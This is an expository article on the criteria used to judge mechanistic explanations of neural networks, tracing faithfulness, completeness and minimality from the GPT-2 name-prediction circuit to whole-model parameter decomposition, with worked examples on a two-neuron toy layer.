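# Faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for mechanistic explanations: from single circuits to whole-model decompositions

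## What does a mechanistic explanation of a neural network consist of?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network by reverse engineering it. Researchers break the network into parts that a person can understand, then try to show how those parts produce what the network does. Such an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong, so the field needs criteria for judging it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for explanations of a single behaviour. Later methods break down a whole network, and the papers presenting them use some of these terms with different meanings. The differences are easier to see in a network small enough to compute by hand.

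### A layer with two neurons

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Training sets the network's weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input. A forward pass is one run from input to output. The target model is the trained network that someone wants to explain.

Here the target model is a single layer with two inputs, two neurons and these weights:

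$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row contains neuron 1's weights and the bottom row contains neuron 2's. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero using the ReLU, one of several nonlinear functions in use. Suppose the input (1, 1) stands for a personal name and (1, −1) for a date. On a name, neuron 1 computes 3 − 1 = 2 and neuron 2 computes 3 + 1 = 4, so the activations are (2, 4). On a date, they are (4, 2).

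In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, a layer does not replace its input with its result. It adds the result to the input. The name therefore leaves the layer as (1, 1) + (2, 4) = (3, 5), and the date as (5, 1). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: the sum of the vector that stood for the word at the start and the outputs of all the layers so far. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer $l$ as

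$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + f^l$$

where $a^l$ comes from the attention part of the layer, which moves information between words, and $f^l$ from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part that contains the neurons. A real MLP has a second weight matrix after the neurons, which the toy layer leaves out. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own result to the stream. All this addition is convenient for interpretability, because a researcher can take one head's contribution out of the sum and let the rest of the network run on.

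### Why neurons, heads and layers make poor parts

Dividing a network into the units its designers defined, such as neurons, doesn't always separate its functions. In the toy layer, neuron 2 responds to names with 4 and to dates with 2, so it has no single function, and the layer's response to a name is split between neurons 1 and 2.

Real networks have the same problem. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, and found that it was not. They call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make weights harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately.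 They also found a function spread over many neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, built from wheel and window detectors, and the next layer distributes the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition. The usual explanation is that a network representing more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time,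 it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

Because these directions overlap, one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours, an effect called interference. Rare features are seldom active together, though, and the nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise. A large network also has much more room than the pentagon example, since a space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

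Elhage and Hume's group were careful about how far their toy results apply to real networks, and they note that some neurons match features cleanly, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1. In large language models this seems to be rare. The neurons in the two-neuron layer above are confusing only because the layer's features lie at an angle to them. The layer is not in superposition, since it has two features and two dimensions.

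Attention heads may be no better. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split up the weights of a four-layer language model, including the matrices that determine which earlier words each head draws on. They found that most of the pieces of those matrices had some weight in every head of the layer, but they treat this as only indirect evidence that computation is spread across heads. That seems right, because a piece can have weight in a head without doing anything important there.

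### A circuit for one task

One response is to keep the network's own units and try to explain only one behaviour at a time. The network can be described as a graph, with its parts as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of this graph that a researcher claims is responsible for one behaviour. Olah and colleagues originally defined circuits with features as the nodes. Wang and colleagues used attention heads, which are coarser but easier to find.

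Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, predicts the next word after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", which can be found by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. They identified 26 heads that carry out most of this procedure. Some detect the repeated name, some stop later heads from attending to it, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

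To propose a circuit for a task is to claim that the network can do the task without its other components, so researchers test the circuit by switching those components off, which is called knockout or ablation. Suppose that a later part of the toy network recognises a name by how much the second number in the residual stream exceeds the first. For a name, the stream holds (3, 5), so this margin is 2. Neuron 2 responds more strongly to names than neuron 1 does, so a researcher might propose neuron 2 alone as the circuit for names. Setting neuron 1 to zero gives (1, 1) + (0, 4) = (1, 5), a margin of 4. Setting it instead to 3, its average over one name and one date, gives (4, 5), a margin of 1. The same circuit therefore produces double the target model's margin when neuron 1 is set to zero, and half when it is set to its average.

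Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when knockouts to zero gave them noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average value of earlier ones. They switched to replacing activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is repeated but preserves the grammar. Averages can also mislead. Rai and colleagues give the example of a part whose activations lie on a circle, where the average is the centre, a value the part never takes. They describe resampling as a remedy, in which the inserted value is the part's activation on another real input.

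A knockout shows how the network behaves without a part, which can differ from what the part was contributing, whatever replacement value is used. For example, GPT-2 small contains what Wang and colleagues call Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over copying the name when the heads that normally copy it are knocked out.

### A sparse dictionary for the activations

Another response gives up the network's own units and looks for better ones in its activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) presents this as an instance of dictionary learning, a standard method for explaining dense vectors as sparse combinations of unknown ones. The researcher trains a small auxiliary network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

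$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j a_j \mathbf{f}_j$$

where the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are learned directions and nearly all the strengths $a_j$ are zero on any one input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) obtains the zeros by adding a penalty on the strengths during training. Each entry of such a dictionary is a latent.

Two latents, (1, 2) and (2, 1), are enough for the toy layer. The name activation (2, 4) is 2 × (1, 2), and the date activation (4, 2) is 2 × (2, 1), so each kind of input needs one latent instead of two neurons. Trained dictionaries reconstruct activations only approximately. If the strength for a name came out at 1.9 instead of 2, the dictionary would return (1.9, 3.8), and the reconstruction error, which is the difference from the true activation, would be (0.1, 0.2).

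The dictionary describes what the layer produced but not how the layer produced it. A transcoder partly fills this gap. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, while a transcoder imitates the way a part of the network turns its input into its output (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). For the toy layer, one could use a name latent that computes $x_1 + x_2$ and a date latent that computes $x_1 - x_2$, with negative values set to zero. The name latent adds its value times (1, 2) to the output, and the date latent adds its value times (2, 1). On a name, their values are 2 and 0, so the output is (2, 4), the same as in the target model.

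Transcoders for language models are far wider than the layers they approximate; those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and predicts a contribution to the output of that MLP and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and traces the steps of a computation through the resulting "replacement model". Some versions add the reconstruction error back in to preserve the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes, but this added error has no interpretation.

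### A sum of components for the weights

The newest approach decomposes a network's weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in its *Paper Summary* of its own method that activations are the inputs and outputs of a network's computations, and that to understand those computations we should study the weights that perform them.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write all the weights of a network as one vector and look for vectors in the same space, called parameter components, that add up to it. They give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector of weights implements it. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and removing the vector has no effect on other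 inputs.

A full component is as large as the model, which makes storing thousands of them expensive. The 2026 method of Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey therefore works with subcomponents, each of which is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row. The toy layer splits into two:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

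We call the pieces on the right A and B. On a name, A produces (2, 4) and B produces (0, 0). On a date, A produces (0, 0) and B produces (4, 2). So on a name, deleting B or scaling it down leaves the output unchanged. This is again a knockout, applied to weights instead of activations. The neurons can't be removed this way, because setting either one to zero changes the layer's output on both names and dates.

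### The same output from a different computation

The toy transcoder matches the layer perfectly on names, dates and any mixture of the two in positive amounts, but not on other inputs, such as (0, 1). For that input, neuron 1 computes −1, which becomes 0, and neuron 2 computes 1, so the layer produces (0, 1). In the transcoder, the name latent is 1 and the date latent is −1, which becomes 0, so the transcoder produces (1, 2). They differ because the layer combines the two signals before removing negative values, while the transcoder removes negative values first. Reconstruction error measured only on names and dates would be zero, so it would not reveal this difference.

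Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey object to transcoders in general on these grounds. A transcoder has a different mathematical form from the network it replaces, so it is hard to relate to the network's actual weights and hard to trust on unfamiliar inputs. They want explanations to be mechanistically faithful, which means reproducing how the model computes as well as its output. They regard a good match of outputs as necessary for this but not sufficient. How much this matters depends on the purpose. The toy transcoder would work very well for finding out what a layer represents on ordinary text.

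The sum A + B has no such problem, because it *is* the weight matrix and so agrees with the layer on (0, 1) and on everything else. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this runs in one direction only: components that sum to the weights must behave like the network when all of them are present, but matching behaviour does not imply matching weights. An exact sum is also very easy to come by. One can split the matrix by rows:

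$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both pieces have rank one and the total is exact, but the pieces are just the two neurons again, with all their confusions.

Two questions remain about the newer methods. The first is how criteria designed for a circuit, which has a fixed list of parts and a single task, change when an explanation covers a whole model and uses different parts on every input. The second is what a researcher learns from finding that a set of components sums exactly to the weights, or that a dictionary's reconstruction error is small. Even with only two neurons, components can sum exactly to the weights and explain nothing, and the wrong computation can give a reconstruction error of zero.

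## What do the three criteria require of a circuit?

All three criteria are computed from the same quantity, a circuit's average score on its task. Wang and colleagues devised the criteria to check their circuit for predicting names in GPT-2 small, and this score depends on several decisions they made about that task.

### How to score a circuit

In indirect object identification, the model completes openings like the earlier one about Mary and John with the name of the person receiving something. Wang and colleagues generated the prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. On each prompt they took the right name's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and subtracted the wrong name's logit. This logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the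 wrong one. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3 per cent of the prompts.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Three Duplicate Token Heads and four Induction Heads detect that a name has appeared before. The Induction Heads depend on two Previous Token Heads. Four S-Inhibition Heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and three Name Mover Heads copy the other name to the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. The remaining eight are Backup Name Mover Heads.

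To score a circuit C, one knocks out every head outside it and averages the logit difference over the prompts. The result is F(C), and F(M) is the score of the whole model M. The knockout replaces each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template so that the grammar matches. The task's own prompts all repeat a name, so averaging over them would preserve the information that there is a repetition and give the circuit part of the answer.

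The MLPs stay switched on throughout. When the researchers knocked out every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. F(C) therefore measures how well 26 heads do the task with all the model's MLPs running, and an explanation in terms of those heads leaves out whatever the MLPs contribute.

### Faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, or 13 per cent of the model's 3.56, so Wang and colleagues credit the circuit with 87 per cent of the model's performance. This is behavioural faithfulness, which compares the circuit's output with the model's, and only on average.

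The researchers became convinced that they needed more than this when they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. Four of the backup heads behave much like Name Mover Heads, two copy both names equally, one copies the repeated name more, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. The Negative Name Mover Heads also suppressed the right answer less than before, and one began to promote it. The researchers guess that the cause is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing, but they did not test this.

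A circuit can leave out the backup heads and still be very faithful. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup heads, no negative heads and fewer of the heads that detect repetition. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so the naive circuit is better by faithfulness alone.

### Completeness

Completeness is a comparison between circuit and model after both have lost the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit,

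$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without the parts in K. If K is empty, this is just the faithfulness gap. If K is the set of Name Mover Heads, the model still has its backup heads and does well, while the naive circuit has nothing left to copy the name with. The same happens whenever a model has two routes to an answer and the circuit contains only one.

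A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all, so the researchers tried removing randomly chosen subsets and each whole class of heads. Every score from these two methods was small for the full circuit. The same methods were enough to show that the naive circuit is incomplete, since the model did much better than it did after the same knockouts.

They then searched for subsets K with high incompleteness scores, adding one head at a time from a random handful of candidates. For the full circuit, the search found scores as high as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. One of the sets consists of two Name Mover Heads, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Most of the sets mix classes like this, so they reveal little about what the circuit is missing. The search found similarly large scores for the naive circuit.

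The definition covers every K, so the 26-head circuit fails it, and Wang and colleagues say that the circuit does not pass the hardest tests. The true worst-case gap may be larger than 3.09, because each step of the search, at least as the appendix describes it, picks the head whose removal changes the circuit's score most, without checking the model's score. A search that directly maximized the gap between the two scores might find worse sets. The tests do show that the full circuit is a better account than the naive one for the kinds of damage a researcher would think to try.

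### Minimality

The last criterion guards against padding, since the whole model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit for anything it does. For each node v in the circuit there should be some set K of other circuit nodes for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. (The formula in the paper's running text is misprinted; this version comes from the caption to its results.) In words, there must be some situation in which removing v makes a difference.

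The set K is needed because some heads are redundant. Removing a backup head from an otherwise intact circuit may have little effect, because the heads it stands in for are still working. To test the two weakest backup heads, Wang and colleagues first removed the other name movers and the negative heads, which left a logit difference of 0.45. Removing either backup head then lowered it to 0.41, a change of about 1 per cent of the model's score. At the top of the range, removing one Duplicate Token Head after the other two changes the logit difference by 1.30, or 37 per cent of the model's score. Each of the 26 heads, tested with its own K, changes the score by at least 1 per cent.

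Minimality is much easier to satisfy than completeness. Completeness must hold for every subset, whereas minimality needs only one favourable subset for each head, and the researchers were free to search for it. One per cent is also a low threshold. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a head counts as needed even if removing it improves the circuit's performance on the task. The negative heads qualify this way. With both removed, the circuit scores 4.07, above the whole model's 3.56.

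In the two-neuron layer, the margin on a name is 2 and each neuron's average value is 3. Suppose the proposed circuit is neuron 2 alone. Knocking out neuron 1 leaves a margin of 1, so the faithfulness gap is 1. If K is neuron 2, removing K leaves the circuit empty with a margin of 0, while the layer still has neuron 1 and a margin of 1, so the incompleteness score is also 1. A circuit of both neurons is the whole layer, so it matches the layer under every knockout. Removing either neuron lowers the margin by 1, so both are needed. This circuit passes all three tests perfectly even though each neuron still mixes names with dates, because the criteria test which units belong in the circuit and not whether the units themselves are sensible.

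### The choice of knockout

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much a circuit's score, such as 87 per cent, depends on the test used. They compared seven earlier studies, found that no two had used the same knockout procedure, and then varied the procedure on the name circuit.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by knocking out whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead cut every connection that wasn't part of the circuit, including those between two heads in the circuit. When they also followed the circuit's word positions, which is arguably the fairest test of the original claim, the median score was well above 100 per cent. This means that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. Scores fell when activations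 were replaced with values from another prompt instead of an average, or when the knockout was applied at every word position instead of following the circuit's positions. Scores rose when the average was taken over a larger set of reference sentences, or when only prompts that mention the giver first were used.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 90 per cent, while averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 112.5. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit substantially higher scores. The percentages for individual prompts also vary widely. The middle half span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers are in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller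 and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts. An average can hide this because overshoots on some prompts cancel out shortfalls on others.

There may be no single correct procedure for knocking out a connection. Miller and colleagues looked at a tiny transformer that had been compiled from a program instead of trained, so its workings were known exactly. At each position, it reported the proportion of characters so far that were "x". One connection in this network carries only information about positions, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if the test is to set its value to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if the test is to replace its value with one from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to perform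 poorly on this network, but they had used replacement values from other inputs, while the "true" circuit they were scored against assumed knockouts to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of knockout for the methods and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same applies to names. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the test isolates the choice between two names. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that a name should come next. These are different tasks, so they can reasonably have different circuits. Faithfulness scores are still useful for comparing two circuits tested with the same procedure, but scores from different papers are hard to compare.

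### The choice of prompts

F is also an average over a particular set of prompts, and small changes to the prompts can make the model behave in ways the circuit does not explain. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict one such case. The circuit's heads find the answer by detecting repetition, so the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to make both names appear twice. As predicted, the model did worse: the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. This is good evidence for the circuit, but the S-Inhibition Heads now also attended to the second mention of the right name, which the original analysis does not cover.

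Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this kind of transfer systematically. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the number of items or the subject matter while keeping the rule that determines the right answer. In name prediction, for example, they used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. For each variant, they used an automatic method to find a circuit made up of the 5 per cent of the model's connections with the largest estimated effects. They then tested each circuit on related variants of the same task.

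Three models gave 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. Name prediction in GPT-2 small gave seven of the 136 pairs, and none of those seven had circuits that transferred in both directions. In another task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with everything knocked out.

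Rai and colleagues did not test the 26-head circuit, so these figures do not show that it would fail on the same variants. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence that a model can do one task in two ways. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, all nine pairs transferred both ways, so a model does not always use a different mechanism when the wording changes.

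A faithfulness score does not show whether a circuit combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions in equal parts and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Separate circuits for the two tasks did poorly on each other's prompts. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the separate circuits. Nearly all of its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. A minimality test probably would not detect the combination either, because removing a connection that matters on half of the prompts still changes the average.

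One remedy is to group the prompts by which connections seem to matter on each one before looking for circuits. This mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. On the other pairs, it was not consistently more informative than random grouping.

### A circuit that outperforms the model

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied the three criteria to a larger circuit in newer models. Their prompts list up to a dozen sentences, each followed by a made-up label such as "foo" for one kind of sentence and "bar" for the other, and end with a new sentence to label. In their account, middle-layer heads store each sentence's class at its label. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them, while "brake" heads suppress the most recent label. The score is a margin, the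 log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm) and on the same scale as the logit difference.

The faithfulness test in Qwen3-4B kept the named heads and replaced the output of every other head, but only at the last position of the prompt. Because the model ran as usual at all earlier positions, the test shows whether the named heads can read the stored labels, but not how the labels are stored.

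The result depended almost entirely on the replacement value. With averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads, because the inserted values were so far from anything the later layers normally receive. With averages over matched prompts, the sets could be distinguished, but only if the prompts also matched in their pair of labels. Gao and Gao didn't match the labels in their first attempt, and found that this mistake can shift results by up to a nat in either direction. The intact model's whole margin on labels like "foo" and "bar" is only 0.55.

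With the mistake corrected, and with replacement values taken from other matched prompts, the margin changed as follows:

| Heads kept at the last position | "foo"/"bar" labels (intact margin 0.55) | Rarer invented words (intact margin 1.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 79 named heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| Random heads, about as many | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| No heads | −0.69 | −0.95 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |
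| Random heads, same number | −0.64 | −0.98 |

Gao and Gao describe the 79 heads as keeping about 60 per cent of the margin, but the figures in the table give about 60 per cent only for the rarer words and about half for "foo" and "bar". When they added 110 heads that they had found using prompts with ordinary words as labels, the circuit's margin was more than twice the intact model's.

They count this as a success because the circuit alone does better than the model, but under the original definition it is a failure. The difference |F(M) − F(C)| is 0.89 for the 189 heads on "foo" and "bar", compared with 0.28 for the 79 heads and 0.69 for no heads. The empty circuit's lower score doesn't make it a better explanation than the 189 heads, because the model can no longer do the task without them. But the overshoot does mean that the circuit is missing something. In the later layers, the heads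 outside the circuit mostly reduce the margin, and that reduction is part of how the model behaves. The name circuit also scored above its model once it had lost its negative heads.

Gao and Gao also call the circuit complete within the layers that do the reading, because removing the leftover heads there no longer lowers the margin. Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness requires removing the same part of the circuit, K, from both the circuit and the model. One result amounts to a single case of that test, with K equal to the entire circuit, but smaller choices of K remain untested. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, removing the circuit's 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 nats for one kind of label and 1.00 for the other, and removing every head lowered it by 0.60 and 1.00. So once the circuit was removed, the remaining heads did nothing to maintain the margin, at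 least at the last position.

Gao and Gao concede the most on minimality. Removing the most important single head worsens the result by only 0.14 nats, and removing the most important reader worsens it by 0.09. Yet removing twenty readers together worsens it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads makes almost no difference. Their explanation is that no head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the output, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. This rules out a circuit with one decisive head, but it does not show that all 189 heads are needed. Under the original criterion, a reader could count as necessary if removing it mattered once enough other readers were gone, but Gao and Gao did not run that test.

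## How were the criteria redefined for a whole model?

The original tests compare average scores on one task and use parts that the network's designers had already defined. A language model does too many things for one logit difference to measure, so a test of a whole-model decomposition has to compare complete outputs on ordinary training data. Training also produces the decomposition's parts, so a loose criterion can lead to bad parts, whereas in the original tests it could only let through a bad selection of heads. The name circuit has the same 26 heads for every prompt, but a decomposition needs a rule that picks the active parts for each input.

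In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed faithfulness, minimality and simplicity as criteria for decomposing a whole model. They also introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method that trains parameter components to meet these criteria. Wang and colleagues had already used the terms "faithfulness" and "minimality", but with different meanings.

### The three losses

APD starts with a fixed number $C$ of components. Each is a vector $P_c$ with one entry for every weight in the target model, and the entries are random at first. Training then adjusts them to lower the sum of three losses, which are numbers that measure how far the components are from meeting each criterion:

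$$L(x)=L_F+\beta L_M(x)+\alpha L_S(x)$$

The subscripts stand for faithfulness, minimality and simplicity, and the researcher chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to set how much each criterion counts. If $\theta^*$ stands for the target model's weights and $i$ runs over all of them, the faithfulness loss is

$$L_F=\sum_i\Big(\theta^*_i-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_{c,i}\Big)^2$$

It is zero when the components sum exactly to the weights, and it doesn't depend on any input or output. In the two-neuron layer, the split into A and B and the split into rows both score zero.

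For minimality, APD runs the model twice on each input. The first run estimates how much each component matters. Removing components and watching the output would answer this directly, but it would take a separate run for every combination. APD uses gradients instead. A gradient measures how fast an output changes as a weight changes, so multiplying the gradients by a component's entries and adding up gives an estimate of what removing the component would do. With $d$ outputs $f_o$, the component's attribution is

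$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

The outputs here are the two neurons' activations. When the input is a name, both neurons are active, and the inner sums are what each component produces by itself, which is (2, 4) for A and (0, 0) for B. A's attribution is √10, or about 3.2, and B's is 0. The row pieces have attributions of about 1.4 and 2.8, so neither can be left out.

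The estimate is less accurate when removing a component switches a neuron on or off. On the input (0, 1), neuron 1 is off, so the gradient through it is zero and B's attribution is 0.7. Removing B would turn neuron 1 on and shift both outputs by 1, an effect of 1.0 on the same scale. In the AXRP interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, one of the method's authors, describes a worse case. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, small changes to the weights that produce this pattern may do almost nothing, even though removing them would have a large effect. He says the team wants to replace gradients.

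The second run keeps only the $k$ components with the largest attributions. It adds them into a new weight vector $\kappa(x)$ and compares the resulting output with the target model's:

$$\kappa(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_c(x)\,P_c,\qquad L_M(x)=D\big(f(x\mid\theta^*),\,f(x\mid\kappa(x))\big)$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the components kept and 0 for the rest, and $D$ is a distance measure such as mean squared error. Training improves the chosen components until they reproduce the output without the others. In practice $k$ is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others. In some experiments Braun and colleagues also trained the components to match some of the model's intermediate activations, because the components might otherwise reach the right output through a different computation.

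The simplicity loss penalises rank. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to each other, and its singular values are the sizes of those pieces, so its rank is the number of singular values above zero. Training by gradients can't minimise a whole-number count directly, so APD uses a smooth substitute based on the Schatten norm, a measure of a matrix's size computed from its singular values:

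$$L_S(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\;\sum_{l,m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p},\qquad 0<p<1$$

where $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in weight matrix $l$. With $p=\tfrac12$, a single singular value of 4 costs 2, while two singular values of 2 cost 2.8. The penalty therefore favours components that concentrate in a few directions. It applies only to components that are active on the input.

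### Why simplicity had to be added

Without the simplicity loss, the best decomposition would be a single component equal to the whole target model. It would satisfy faithfulness because it sums to the model's weights, and minimality because no input needs more than one component. Sharkey uses this example in AXRP to explain why these two criteria are not enough. When training determines the components, it can always reduce their number by making them larger. This problem did not arise in the same form for circuits because attention heads have a fixed size.

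The two-neuron layer shows what each criterion rules out:

| Decomposition | Sums to the weights? | Components needed on a name | Total rank of those components |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix as one component | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| One component per neuron | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Braun and colleagues motivate minimality and simplicity with the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best account of some data is the shortest one. Here, the data are which components affected the output on each input, and how strongly. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per strength, listing every strength takes 8,192 bits per input. If only five strengths are above zero, listing just those five takes 90 bits, with 8 bits for each strength and 10 bits for a label identifying its component.

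A component of higher rank needs more than one strength, because each of its rank-one pieces has its own. If $r_c$ is the total rank of component $c$ across all the weight matrices and $\alpha$ is now the number of bits per strength, the description length is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\big(\alpha\, r_c+\log_2 C\big)$$

The $\log_2 C$ term charges for each active component, which gives minimality, and the $\alpha r_c$ term charges for rank, which gives simplicity.

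The formula also determines when two rank-one pieces should form one component. With the numbers above, two separate pieces take 36 bits to describe when both are active and 18 when only one is. A merged component takes 26 bits in either case. Merging therefore gives a shorter description if both pieces are active on more than four ninths of the inputs that use either of them. A larger $\alpha$ makes merging less worthwhile, and at $\alpha=0$ rank adds no bits, so everything merges back into the target model. The researcher has to choose $\alpha$, which sets how finely the explanation divides the model. Sharkey doubts that description length can single out one best setting, and expects a range of trade-offs instead.

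A description may not need a separate strength for each unit of rank, since APD gives each component a single attribution whatever its rank. If that one number were enough, rank would drop out of the formula. The argument would still support using few components, but the simplicity loss would need a separate justification. One reasonable justification, unrelated to saving bits, is that small parts are easier to understand.

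The choice of inputs also affects which pieces merge. When Daniel Filan interviewed Sharkey for AXRP, he asked how APD would decompose a car, whose speedometer and steering wheel are both in use whenever it moves. Since they are always active together, treating them as one component would give a shorter description. Sharkey replied that the answer depends on which function of the car one wants to explain, and agreed that separating two mechanisms requires inputs on which one is active without the other. Circuits similarly depend on the choice of prompts.

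### What happened to the original criteria

The table below matches each requirement to the name it has in the two settings.

| Requirement | For a circuit (2022) | In APD (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural faithfulness: the selected parts, run alone, give about the same output as the model | "Faithfulness", as an average over one task | Part of the minimality loss, for each input |
| Parameter faithfulness: the components sum to the model's weights | No counterpart | "Faithfulness" |
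| Completeness: circuit and model stay similar after losing the same parts of the circuit | "Completeness" | Not on the list |
| No needless parts | "Minimality": each part matters in some setting | "Minimality": as few parts as possible are active on each input |
| Simplicity: each part contains little machinery | No counterpart | "Simplicity" |

The minimality loss tests behavioural faithfulness with a limit on the number of parts. It is stricter in one way than Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score. Errors on different prompts could cancel out in the name circuit's average, but APD measures the distance between outputs on each input before averaging, so every error adds to the loss.

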